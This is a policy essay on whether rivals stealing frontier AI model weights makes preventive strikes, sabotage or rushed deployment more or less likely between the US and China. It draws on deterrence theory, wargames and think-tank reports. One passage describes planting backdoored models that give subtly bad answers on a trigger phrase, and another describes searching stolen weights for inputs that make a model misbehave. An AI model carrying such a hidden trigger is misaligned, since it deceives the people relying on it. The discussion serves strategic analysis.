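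Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without needing human researchers, less than a year away. The evidence from 2026 supports a one-time doubling of the pace better than it supports doubling times that keep getting shorter. With task lengths doubling about every 3.5 months, a thief with a nine-month delay could already be behind by a factor of about six in task length. Monthly doubling, which would put the thief behind by a factor of 512, is still a forecast.

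### Nuclear weapons as a limit on dominance

A leader with far better AI would still face its rival's nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to remove this obstacle. States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could destroy its country, but a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. By the same reasoning, the United States still couldn't safely conquer China even if AI transformed the American economy.

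Fearon sees only two ways around this. The leader could destroy or disable nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or build a nearly perfect defense. For a disarming strike, the leader would have to find the rival's submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden warheads, and destroy them all at about the same time. If the rival has eight submarines at sea and the leader has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all eight is only 66%. Winter-Levy says that a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could make the attack a disaster.

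Better AI might raise the 95%, but the leader would have trouble knowing by how much. Engineers can test a missile or a sensor, but they can't rehearse an attack on another country's entire arsenal. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an untested operation with thousands of uncertain steps. An AI that had been right about many other military questions would deserve some trust. But here the rival would be trying hard to deceive it, and one hidden mistake, such as taking a decoy for a submarine, could affect the whole plan.

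The rival also has cheap ways to make the task harder, such as building decoys, hiding trucks under netting, or choosing their routes at random so that no AI can predict them. Fearon adds that a state worried about missile defenses could smuggle nuclear devices into the leader's country and hide them there. A researcher he consulted suggested keeping missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China, out of reach of the forces that hunt them at sea.

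To avoid domination, the laggard only has to keep enough weapons safe to retaliate. Many of these measures need no advanced AI, so it doesn't have to steal a model that matches the leader's. A copy that is nine months old and eight times less capable could still help by searching the laggard's own command networks for flaws, though it would miss those that only the newest model could find. The laggard's nuclear weapons also help it survive a long series of failed thefts better than the comparison of E with D suggests.

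Fearon's argument is weakest where technology could change quickly, because he judges future technology by what engineers can imagine now. He compares debates about unlimited AI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, and he is right that nobody can plan against an AI that can do anything. He accepts that his conclusion would fail if AI allowed highly effective mind control, which he considers fanciful.

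Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, share most of Fearon's doubts but worry more about timing. They think the danger depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals adapt, which would leave the rivals vulnerable for a time. A leader that covered the ocean floor with sensors would give its rivals plenty of warning. But if its AI learned to find mobile launchers in satellite images it was already collecting, its rivals might not notice. This would require no construction, so the leader could have a usable advantage within months, before spies had stolen the model. Rivals unaware of the danger would also have no reason to change how they move their launchers.

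A short lead could also be valuable without being decisive. Fearon thinks that the first state to exploit AI in battle might seize disputed territory. He also thinks that a state able to fix its own networks while disabling its enemy's could gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a time. He gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example of a war where better targeting could matter. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of advantage subnuclear dominance. The leader might need only weeks or months to achieve it, and the laggard might think it worth a risky attack to prevent this, even if its own nuclear weapons were safe.

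### The time needed to build things

AI can shorten research much more than construction. Fearon observes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, supply contracts and training programs, each requiring many small decisions by people who disagree. In the same collection, Karl Mueller assumes that even after AI surpasses people at a broad range of tasks, armed forces and economies will need more than a few years to integrate it widely.

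Suppose a national missile defense takes 20 months to design and 36 months to build. If AI sped up the design tenfold, the total would fall from 56 months to 38, still more than four times the nine months a thief needs in the running example. A hundredfold speedup would save less than two further months. The laggard could also watch the construction from space and begin preparing countermeasures before stealing anything.

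AI could speed up construction too, by running factories better or directing robots. But existing factories would have to build the first robots, and existing power stations would have to power them. If each generation of machines built the next one faster, construction times might eventually fall sharply as well. The laggard would probably have a stolen model by then, although it might have fewer factories to use it in.

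A leader that had to build something large would therefore probably need years to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, which is long enough for several thefts. Against a state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, the leader might need only months, since it wouldn't have to find every submarine or build a missile defense. China can therefore count on theft for protection more than many smaller states can, because it has nuclear weapons and a good chance of stealing American models, and they have neither.

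Hacking and intelligence analysis are the most likely ways for a leader to gain a decisive advantage before a thief catches up, because they use computers, satellites and network access the leader already has. A cyberattack on China's nuclear command system, for example, might need no new hardware. But Fearon expects the effects of such an attack to be temporary, so the leader would have to destroy China's weapons or overthrow its government before China restored communications. To destroy the weapons, it would have to find the same submarines and mobile launchers as in any other disarming strike, perhaps in only hours or days.

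## Whether a lagging state would steal instead of attack

A lagging state could both steal a model and attack the project that made it, though the argument from theft treats these as alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights and secret damage to training runs on the same step of their ladder, and a state willing to do one may well be willing to do the other. Expected theft prevents attacks only if it makes the laggard less willing to launch them, which depends on the kind of attack and on when the laggard would have to decide.

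### Why theft can take the place of sabotage

Theft is usually less risky for a lagging state than an attack. A spying operation may take years, but it doesn't kill people or destroy buildings, and states have long tolerated one another's espionage in a way that they don't tolerate missile strikes. Theft is also easier to deny, because the leading state may never notice that a file was copied, whereas it would look for someone to blame if a data center exploded.

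The biggest difference between theft and sabotage is that theft makes the laggard better at AI, while sabotage only slows the leader. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that stealing American AI technology would help China's own industry and undermine American markets and influence. Sabotage could achieve only the second. Lohn added that AI companies hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, so an intruder who came to steal a model could take those lists too.

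The earlier example of a strike shows how theft can replace an attack. A good chance of stealing the model in time cut the probability of domination from 0.7 to about 0.15. The laggard's leaders would then lose 20 by striking, to avoid a loss of only about 8 on average.

However, a lagging state can't steal a finished model until training ends. Its spies might copy a half-trained version, but that would be weaker. Sabotage works best during training, because one ruined run can set the leader back by months. A lagging state that waits to steal the finished model therefore gives up its best opportunity for sabotage before it knows whether the theft will succeed. If the theft fails, the leader will have a working model and backup copies in several places, so an attack will achieve less.

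### When the two go together

To copy a model, spies must enter the developer's network, find the weights and move the file without being noticed. An intruder who can do this can usually do damage too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists this among the basic features of cyberspace, calling attack a "lesser included case" of espionage. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) similarly warns that China could use compromised supply chains both to watch American data centers and to sabotage them. A government that prepares to steal a model therefore acquires much of what it would need to attack, whether or not it plans an attack.

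But an intruder who uses this access for sabotage may lose it. When training runs start to fail, engineers investigate and may find the intruder. American military planners call this problem "intelligence gain/loss" and compare what an attack would achieve with the information their access would otherwise keep providing. A spy agency that expects to keep copying new models has a strong reason to oppose sabotage. It would also oppose a missile strike, because it couldn't steal models from a destroyed data center. This is probably the most dependable way theft restrains a laggard, because agencies already protect good sources and the country's leaders don't have to hold any particular theory about AI.

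Mild sabotage can nevertheless be more useful to a state that steals than to one that doesn't. If the laggard's own research is so far behind that three more months wouldn't help, delaying the leader by three months only postpones the danger. But if the laggard has spies at work, the delay gives them more time. In the running example, the spies have nine months to get a copy. Three extra months reduce the chance that they will be too late from 22% to 14%, and the probability of domination from about 0.15 to 0.09. An attack that only briefly delays the leader therefore complements theft, while one that would cripple the leader for years makes theft less necessary.

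A thief could also copy the model and then damage the original. Destroying the leader's best model without having a copy might at most bring the leader back to the laggard's level, while destroying it after copying it would put the laggard ahead. Destroying the original would be very hard, because developers keep backups and run popular models in many data centers. Corrupting the leader's next training run is more realistic. If the leader's next two models disappoint, a laggard with a copy of the current one may catch up without stealing anything more. Whoever holds the weights can also privately search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and then use them against the leader's systems.

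Sabotage through computers is less reliable than these possibilities suggest. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, partly because attackers struggle to predict the results. AI may change this. For now, a thief can check the result by running the copy, while a saboteur may never learn whether the sabotage or the developer's own mistakes made a model disappointing. Cautious leaders who would have to explain a failed operation to their colleagues have a further reason to prefer theft.

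A lagging state can also steal a model before deciding whether to attack. In April 2026, when Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, Lohn pointed out that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. The same applies to any model that a company keeps to itself. If the stolen model was weaker than the lagging state had feared, that state would have less reason to attack. It would have more reason if the model was stronger than it had thought, for example if the model could shut down its power grid, and particularly if it knew that the leading state was already training a successor.

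### What participants chose in simulated crises

Nobody has publicly documented a state choosing between stealing a frontier model and sabotaging it. The nearest evidence comes from exercises in which Americans imagine that China is ahead or soon will be. RAND runs one such series, Day After AGI, about artificial general intelligence, or AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Participants discuss a crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend a course of action to the president.

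In six runs of RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise (March 2026), participants faced a Chinese model that was better at cyber operations than anything the United States had. They favored acquiring the model or disrupting it. This supports the premise that a lagging state would try to steal, but not the idea that it would steal instead of attacking, because participants were drawn to both. A better test would be to tell some groups that the model was easy to steal and others that it was impossible to steal, and see whether the first groups were less interested in disruption.

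*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another exercise, Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed that its AI had reached AGI and asked the government for support. Participants had to judge whether either claim was believable and what coming second would mean.

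Participants' answers depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage took more seriously options that could help American AI but destabilize relations with China. They advocated a more aggressive response, which would require the government to cut short its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

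This is the best evidence that the argument from theft addresses the right belief. If fear of a lasting first-mover advantage makes people favor aggressive measures, showing them that spies will soon end the advantage should make them less aggressive. But six discussions can't establish that the belief caused the preference, since people who already favored confrontation may also have found first-mover advantages more plausible. The participants who feared such an advantage also thought there was little time, and advisers who believe that might be unwilling to wait several months for spies to succeed. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an advantage would last. A government that couldn't do this wouldn't know how much theft would help.

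A larger set of games points the same way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI's future, and concludes that AI races are destabilizing and that international cooperation is crucial. Its conclusions are based on what the facilitators noticed over four years, and the study wasn't designed to compare theft with sabotage.

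No exercise of this kind is a forecast. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of the Day After AGI series as "not prediction but preparedness". The RAND exercises also concern American decisions, while China is currently the most important laggard. Chinese leaders might trust their spies more than the participants trusted theirs, and they have less to lose from a slowdown in AI because their companies are behind.

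### The CNAS report and its reception

The most discussed American plan for what to do if China reaches AGI first is *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes asks what each country would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting that China will get there first.

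The report's summary recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. It separately recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would consider when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which Stokes describes how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thought "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also wrote that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." But the report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The report presents strikes as something for the government to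 study and does not recommend carrying them out.

Under this plan, the United States would intervene to stop China from getting AGI, and would steal the model if China got it anyway. The summary also argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence. If that takes years, American spies would have time to steal the model, and the case for bombing the project first becomes much weaker. Stokes also warns that the two stages may be hard to tell apart if nobody knows when AGI has arrived. A government might then strike a project that was nowhere near AGI, or wait to steal a model that China was already using against it.

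According to the Taiwanese site Yam News, Stokes said at an online event in early September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were necessary. He also acknowledged that strikes could drag the two countries into full-scale war. These remarks are about preparing for a decision, but they are more specific than the report's summary, which mentions only an exercise.

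William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, replied that attacking a data center because of how China might use it would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies to preventive strikes in general, because the attacker accepts a certain, immediate danger to avoid an uncertain, later one. Expected theft strengthens the objection by making the later danger less likely, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

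In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He wanted China to hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region first, and then targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu holds no office and said he aimed to prevent war. He believes that Washington might risk a strike if it thought China wouldn't retaliate in kind.

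In terms of the strike inequality, Hu wants to raise the cost of an attack, whereas expected theft lowers its benefit. Raising the cost has a serious drawback here, because American commanders who saw an intercontinental missile approaching couldn't be sure that its warhead was conventional. Delaney raised the same problem about Chinese strikes on American data centers.

American officials are evidently interested in stealing Chinese AI, though Hu doesn't suggest that the United States could relax because it might do so. Stokes noted that for decades US intelligence agencies hadn't been organized to gather technological secrets. Less than two weeks after the report appeared, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced a broader espionage effort against China. He said that private Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets, according to a later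 column by Hu. Such espionage could give the United States an alternative to strikes if it ever fell behind.

China, by contrast, denies stealing. In the same column, Hu called it a joke to say that Chinese AI rose by copying, and quoted a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman who attributed its progress to self-reliance. A government that denies stealing can't reassure its rival by saying that it has no need to attack because it expects to steal the next model. The leader has to guess whether the laggard is holding back for that reason, and may prepare for an attack that the laggard doesn't intend to make.

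Some attacks on data centers have nothing to do with who leads in AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centers will attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. A state that wants to hurt an enemy's economy in wartime gains little by copying a model instead of attacking.

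### Whether the laggard can trust its copy

A stolen model may not be safe to use. Developers can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, date or type of task, and then to give subtly bad answers. A leader that expected theft could leave such a model where spies would find it. The CIA did something similar in the early 1980s. After learning which Western technology Soviet spies were after, it arranged for them to obtain flawed designs and defective components. Even if the stolen model contained no trap, another country would have trained it, for purposes and with values that the thief might not fully understand.

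Testing has limits, because a team can ask the model millions of questions and never use the phrase that triggers the hidden behavior. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. If it is used to find flaws in programs, engineers can check each reported flaw by trying to exploit it. If it writes much of the code for its own successor, or a general relies on its advice during a crisis, a subtle error could do great harm before anyone noticed. So the laggard could use a copy it doubted for hacking almost immediately, but would be foolish to rely on it for the work that would help it most in a long competition.

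Distrust therefore lengthens the absorption time. Suppose the laggard's security services insist on six months of testing, so that absorption takes nine months instead of three. If the leader still needs 12 months for a decisive advantage, the spies must now deliver a copy within three months. With an average theft lag of six months, the chance that they will be too late rises from 22% to 61%. The probability of domination rises from about 0.15 to 0.42, just above the 0.4 at which the strike in the example becomes worthwhile. A laggard with excellent spies could still decide to attack because it didn't trust the copy they stole.

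If the leading state plants corrupted models, or lets it be known that some models are corrupted, theft becomes less useful to the lagging state. But the lagging state also loses its reason to feel safe. A frightened government could skip the tests and put a model it doesn't understand into its armed forces because it fears falling behind more than a malfunction.

### Security that is about to tighten

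A lagging state that counts on theft has a reason to fear better security. If the leading state moves its next model to an isolated site with vetted staff, the spies may lose their access just before the model that matters most is finished. The lagging state's government would then expect domination by the leading state to become much more likely, and would know that the same measures would soon keep its saboteurs out.

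Suppose a lagging state would lose 20 by launching a cyberattack on the leader's project and 100 if the leader came to dominate it. The attack has a 50% chance of preventing domination while the laggard's hackers have access, but only a 10% chance once the leader tightens security.

| Situation | Probability of domination | Chance that the attack prevents it | Expected saving from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
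| Weak security that will last | 0.15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Weak security that will soon end | 0.70 | 0.5 | 35 |
| Strong security already in place | 0.70 | 0.1 | 7 |

An attack is worthwhile for the laggard only in the middle row. While security is weak, the laggard relies on its spies. Once security is strong, it would like to attack but has little chance of success. The dangerous period is in between, when it still has access but expects to lose it. Spy agencies usually object to sabotage because it would expose a valuable source, but that objection is weaker when the source is about to be lost anyway.

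Missile strikes are different because better network security doesn't protect a building from them. If the laggard could attack just as effectively next year, tighter security would make a strike more attractive but not more urgent. A strike would become more urgent if the leader were also moving its chips underground. That work is slow, so the laggard could watch it for years and know roughly when its last chance to strike would come.

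Israel faced a similar decision over Iran's nuclear program. In 2012 its defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its enrichment equipment would be too well protected for Israel to destroy. Israel didn't attack that year, and by the time it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, much of that equipment had long been underground. A government that may soon lose its chance to attack is under pressure to act, but other considerations can outweigh that pressure, including the hope that an ally or a later opportunity will solve the problem.

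The laggard could also take a milder step than attacking and steal the best model its spies can reach before the leader shuts them out. It could work with the copy, but the copy would start to become outdated immediately. A last theft therefore postpones the problem, and it can bring the lockout sooner if the leader notices.

*AI 2027* (2025), the scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes this dilemma from the Chinese side. In 2026, Chinese leaders believe that they can steal model weights from the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. They have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one and risk losing access. They wait, and their spies steal Agent-2 in early 2027.

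The theft doesn't calm the rivalry. OpenBrain detects the transfer and tells the White House, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on China's leading AI company in retaliation. The attacks do little damage because China has already isolated its main data center from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Meanwhile, OpenBrain uses its own copies of Agent-2 to speed up its research and soon has a much better model than the one China stole.

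The scenario is fiction and assumes that AI research accelerates sharply, which makes a single stolen copy lose its value fastest. With slower progress, the same theft might have kept China close for a year or more. In the story, China does choose theft over attack, which is consistent with the argument. The United States, which had the better model throughout, launches the first cyberattacks after the theft.

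## Pressure on the leader to act before its lead is stolen

A leader that expects a rival to copy its model expects to lose power, because it will no longer be the only state that has the model. If it can gain something only while it is ahead, it has a reason to hurry. Strategists call this use-it-or-lose-it pressure, a phrase from nuclear planning, where a commander whose missiles are easy to destroy may want to launch them before the enemy's arrive. The comparison isn't exact, because a copied model, unlike a destroyed missile, is still worth a great deal to its maker. The pressure therefore depends partly on how much the leader would mind having an equal.

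### When a short lead is worth using

Acting early pays for the leader when

gain from using the lead now − cost of using it now > value of waiting

If nobody could steal its model, the leader would often do better to wait while it tested the model, consulted its allies and looked for ways to get what it wants without a war. Expected theft makes waiting less valuable, because the lead may be too small to use once T + A has passed. But it can also reduce the value of acting now, since a slow plan may not be complete before the thief catches up.

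The running example shows both effects. Spies take six months on average to steal the model, the thief needs three more to use it well, and the laggard's own research is too slow to matter. These are the leader's chances of completing a plan while it is still ahead:

| Time the plan takes | Start now | Start in 3 months | Start in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 85% | 51% |
| 3 months | 100% | 61% | 37% |
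| 6 months | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 12 months | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Waiting six months cuts a three-month plan's chance of success from 100% to 37%, and a 12-month plan's from 22% to 8%. A leader with the longer plan already expected to fail, so it has little to lose by waiting. Theft therefore creates the most pressure to act early when the leader has a quick way to exploit its lead, such as a cyberattack. If dominance requires a new missile defense, theft will probably spoil the plan whenever the leader starts.

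Suppose the leader values dominance at 100 and has a three-month plan for achieving it. Starting today would bring losses of 50, counting retaliation and accidents, while six months of testing and diplomacy would reduce the losses to 20. If nobody could steal the model, the leader would wait, because waiting would yield 80 and acting now only 50. With theft likely, it has only a 37% chance of still being far enough ahead in six months, and that chance is worth about 29. Otherwise it ends up level with its rival. A leader that sees no value in equality will therefore act now, while one that values equality at 40 will wait, because waiting is worth about 55 to it. The two choices are equally good when equality is worth about 33.

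Much of the disagreement about use-it-or-lose-it pressure is about that last number, the value a government places on equality with its rival. The United States lived for decades beside a Soviet Union that could destroy it, and most Americans would rate that situation far better than a war. A government convinced that its rival would use the model to attack might value equality at close to zero.

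The example assumes that the leader knows whether it is still ahead, but it may not, because a theft can go unnoticed. The leader could then believe that only it had the model and launch a cyberattack against a rival that had spent months using a stolen copy to repair its networks.

### Skipping safety work

The simplest way to use a lead is to deploy the model before checks on it are finished. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a mistake does not make competitors more patient when the mistake would ruin everyone, because a state that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival causes it. This is an exception to economists' usual expectation that the risk of a serious mistake makes competitors more patient.

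A simplified version of Tan's model shows why. Suppose deployment has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which each state loses 1,000. If all goes well, the first state to deploy gains 100 and the other gains nothing. Going first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000, or −230, and coming second is worth −300, so going first is better by 70. If each state would lose 10,000 in a disaster, the values are −2,930 and −3,000. The difference is still 70 because the expected loss from disaster is the same whoever deploys first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy despite an expected loss.

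Tan proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. If the second state gained 80 instead of nothing, going first would be better by only 14. Theft also shares the prize, though involuntarily, so it should make both states less eager to rush. An earlier model, in RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a choice between safe and reckless development. According to Tan, mutual caution can be stable in this model when the harm from losing control of the AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Anything that shrinks the first-mover advantage, including theft, makes that condition easier to meet.

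But the disaster cancels out only because each state expects the other to deploy soon. A leader whose rival has nothing comparable can reduce the danger to everyone by testing for longer. Once a thief has a copy, it may run the model untested, and the leader's extra testing then protects people much less. Expected theft therefore reduces both the gain from rushing and the benefit of caution. The first effect is likely to be stronger if the leader expects the thief to test the model carefully, and the second if it expects the thief to use the model immediately.

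Haste can also make the theft happen sooner. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that fierce competition leads companies and countries to neglect security as well as safety, and says this is already visible among companies. A leader that deploys early to act before the theft gives more people and machines access to the model, which shortens T and increases the pressure to hurry.

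A rushed deployment may also waste the lead. RAND (2026) argues that the value of AI to a country will depend on how much of its benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A leader with six months before theft gains very little from its early start if it spends four of them repairing the damage from a model it released too soon.

### Coercing the rival or disabling its chips

A leader could instead use its months ahead to demand that the laggard close its largest AI projects, admit inspectors or drop a territorial claim. Expected theft gives the leader a reason to make such demands soon, and the laggard an equally good reason to stall. A laggard that expects to have a working copy in nine months only has to keep the talks going until then. The leader would have to set a short deadline and convince the laggard that it was serious. Using a cyberweapon to demonstrate its power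 might also make the weapon less effective, because the laggard could then start repairing the flaws it exploits.

Attacks on the laggard's chips become more attractive if the leader doubts that it can protect its weights, since a stolen model is useless without compute. Export controls limit the laggard's compute peacefully, but sabotage or missile strikes on data centers would go much further. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, destroying half of China's would raise the ratio to 18 to one. That would badly slow a thief that wanted to run the model as millions of AI researchers and workers. It would do much less to prevent the thief from using the model for hacking, which takes far fewer chips.

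An attack on chips is less urgent than an attack on a training run, because it would still hurt a thief after the theft. A leader confident of detecting a theft could therefore wait. But that confidence would often be misplaced, and the laggard could use the delay to spread its chips among more sites.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over ostensibly harmless activity. They allow, though, that either might risk nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A leading country worried about theft has a weaker motive, since it would be fighting to stop its rival from catching up, not to avoid being dominated. But its government may not see the difference so clearly if it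 thinks a stolen model would be the rival's first step toward overtaking it.

### Attacks to protect a monopoly

Political scientists have long studied why a state that expects to lose its advantage may attack the state that is catching up. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this research to AGI. They ask how the approach of AGI would affect relations between states, setting aside whether it is technically near.

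Their framework has four variables: the shift in power that a state expects, including how fast it will come and how long it will last; how well the available means of attack would work; what the state would lose by using them; and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it was stronger. Burdette and Demelash use the framework to examine three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which include strikes short of war.

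This finding is a problem for the argument from theft, which explains why a laggard would not attack to prevent a monopoly. The leader, however, has a monopoly to preserve, and theft threatens it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if states believe AGI gives a decisive advantage, they have an incentive to go to war to keep their adversaries from obtaining it. That incentive applies as much to a leader trying to prevent the theft of its AGI as to a laggard trying to prevent the leader from building it.

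Expected theft affects the two states differently under each of the four variables:

| Variable | Laggard that might attack to prevent a monopoly | Leader that might attack to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Theft makes the leader's gain smaller and shorter | Theft brings the leader's loss closer |
| Effectiveness of force | Little change | Force can destroy chips, but hardly every copy of a stolen file |
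| Cost of force | Little change | Higher if the laggard already has a working copy |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | Lower if the laggard expects to be strong enough to resist demands | Higher if the leader takes theft as proof of hostility |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the laggard has a 2% chance of attacking to prevent a monopoly and the leader has a 4% chance of attacking to preserve one, for a total of 6%. If expected theft halves the laggard's 2% but raises the leader's 4% by half, the total rises to 7%. Expected theft would lower the total only if it raised the leader's 4% by less than a quarter. Evidence that it makes the laggard less likely to attack is therefore not enough to show whether it makes war less likely.

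Burdette and Demelash's ranking of the two dangers is plausible for a reason that has little to do with theft. A laggard that attacks before AGI exists has to act on a forecast, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A leader that already has AGI has seen what it can do and may have better weapons because of it. Still, no state has had AGI, so the ranking is a judgment about hypothetical cases and could easily be wrong.

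The same paper contains support for the other side. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its finding that an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will transform the economy and give its owner a decisive military edge, and even more likely if they expect "rapid changes and durable first-mover advantages". Nobody who expects theft should expect a durable advantage. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, adds that if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. Expected theft could reassure them similarly. But slow adoption, unlike theft alone, would also reassure the leader, because its rival would need years to exploit a stolen copy.

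The pressure on the leader to act is greatest when theft takes long enough for the leader to do something with its monopoly, but not so long that it can't yet see the monopoly ending. If spies copied every model within days of its completion, the leader would never have a monopoly to preserve, and if theft took ten years, it would feel no hurry. Evidence on current security suggests a lag of about several months, which could well fall between these extremes.

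### Why a leader might let its lead lapse

The United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union. This is encouraging, although American intelligence analysts had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the country's leaders didn't know their monopoly was in its last months. Israel, by contrast, is widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, and it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. How much a war would hurt the attacker seems to explain the difference better than any general willingness to accept equals. If so, China would be much safer from attack than a weaker country that had stolen an American model.

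A lead that everyone knows to be brief may also not be worth fighting for. An attack on the laggard's data centers wouldn't destroy every copy of a stolen model or stop spies from stealing the next one. To keep its monopoly, the leader would have to attack again whenever the laggard rebuilt. If each attack reduced the leader's payoff by 20 and preserved its monopoly for two years, keeping the monopoly for ten years would reduce the payoff by 100, the full value of dominance in the earlier example.

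The leader might gain little even from a war that it won. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI on the battlefield would face many of the difficulties that already make decisive victories rare in major wars. Policymakers who accept this have less reason to race in secret or to attack, and those who don't may still hesitate. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

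A leader can also make equality less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI instead of trying to win the race. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter any new military capabilities its adversaries get from AI. In the earlier example, the leader acted early only if it valued equality below about 33. Better defenses against a rival with the same model would raise the value the leader places on equality, making it more willing to wait. Unlike an attack, these defenses would also be useful if the theft had already happened.

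### Tighter security or a bargain

Better protection for weights reduces the pressure on the leader to act early. If new security measures double the average theft lag from six months to 12, the chance that the leader can wait six months and still complete its three-month plan rises from 37% to 61%. The leader would then act early only if it valued equality below about 4, instead of below 33.

Security that lengthens the theft lag can reassure the leader but alarm the laggard, because it makes the leader more likely to dominate. For a given conversion time, there may be no theft lag that reassures both. If the leader needs many years to turn its lead into dominance, this conflict mostly disappears, because the laggard can tolerate quite good security.

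Security against saboteurs is less of a problem than security against thieves. As Clark reports, the RAND paper recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that nobody can stop a country's AI program by destroying a few sites. Hendrycks and colleagues advise nearly the opposite, because they want data centers to stay vulnerable so that threats of sabotage remain credible. If the laggard hardened its sites, the leader would have less chance of making stolen weights useless by force. If both states did so, each could worry less about the other's intentions, but neither could easily stop a project that was about to go badly wrong.

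Expected theft also gives the leader a reason to bargain soon, because its model is worth more in a trade while nobody else has it. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes technology-sharing agreements as one way to make the status quo more attractive than an attack. The leader gives up a lot by sharing technology it could otherwise keep, but much less if spies would take it within a year anyway. However, the laggard won't offer much for technology it expects to get free. It might still offer something for reliable access, technical help and assurance that the copy contains no trap.

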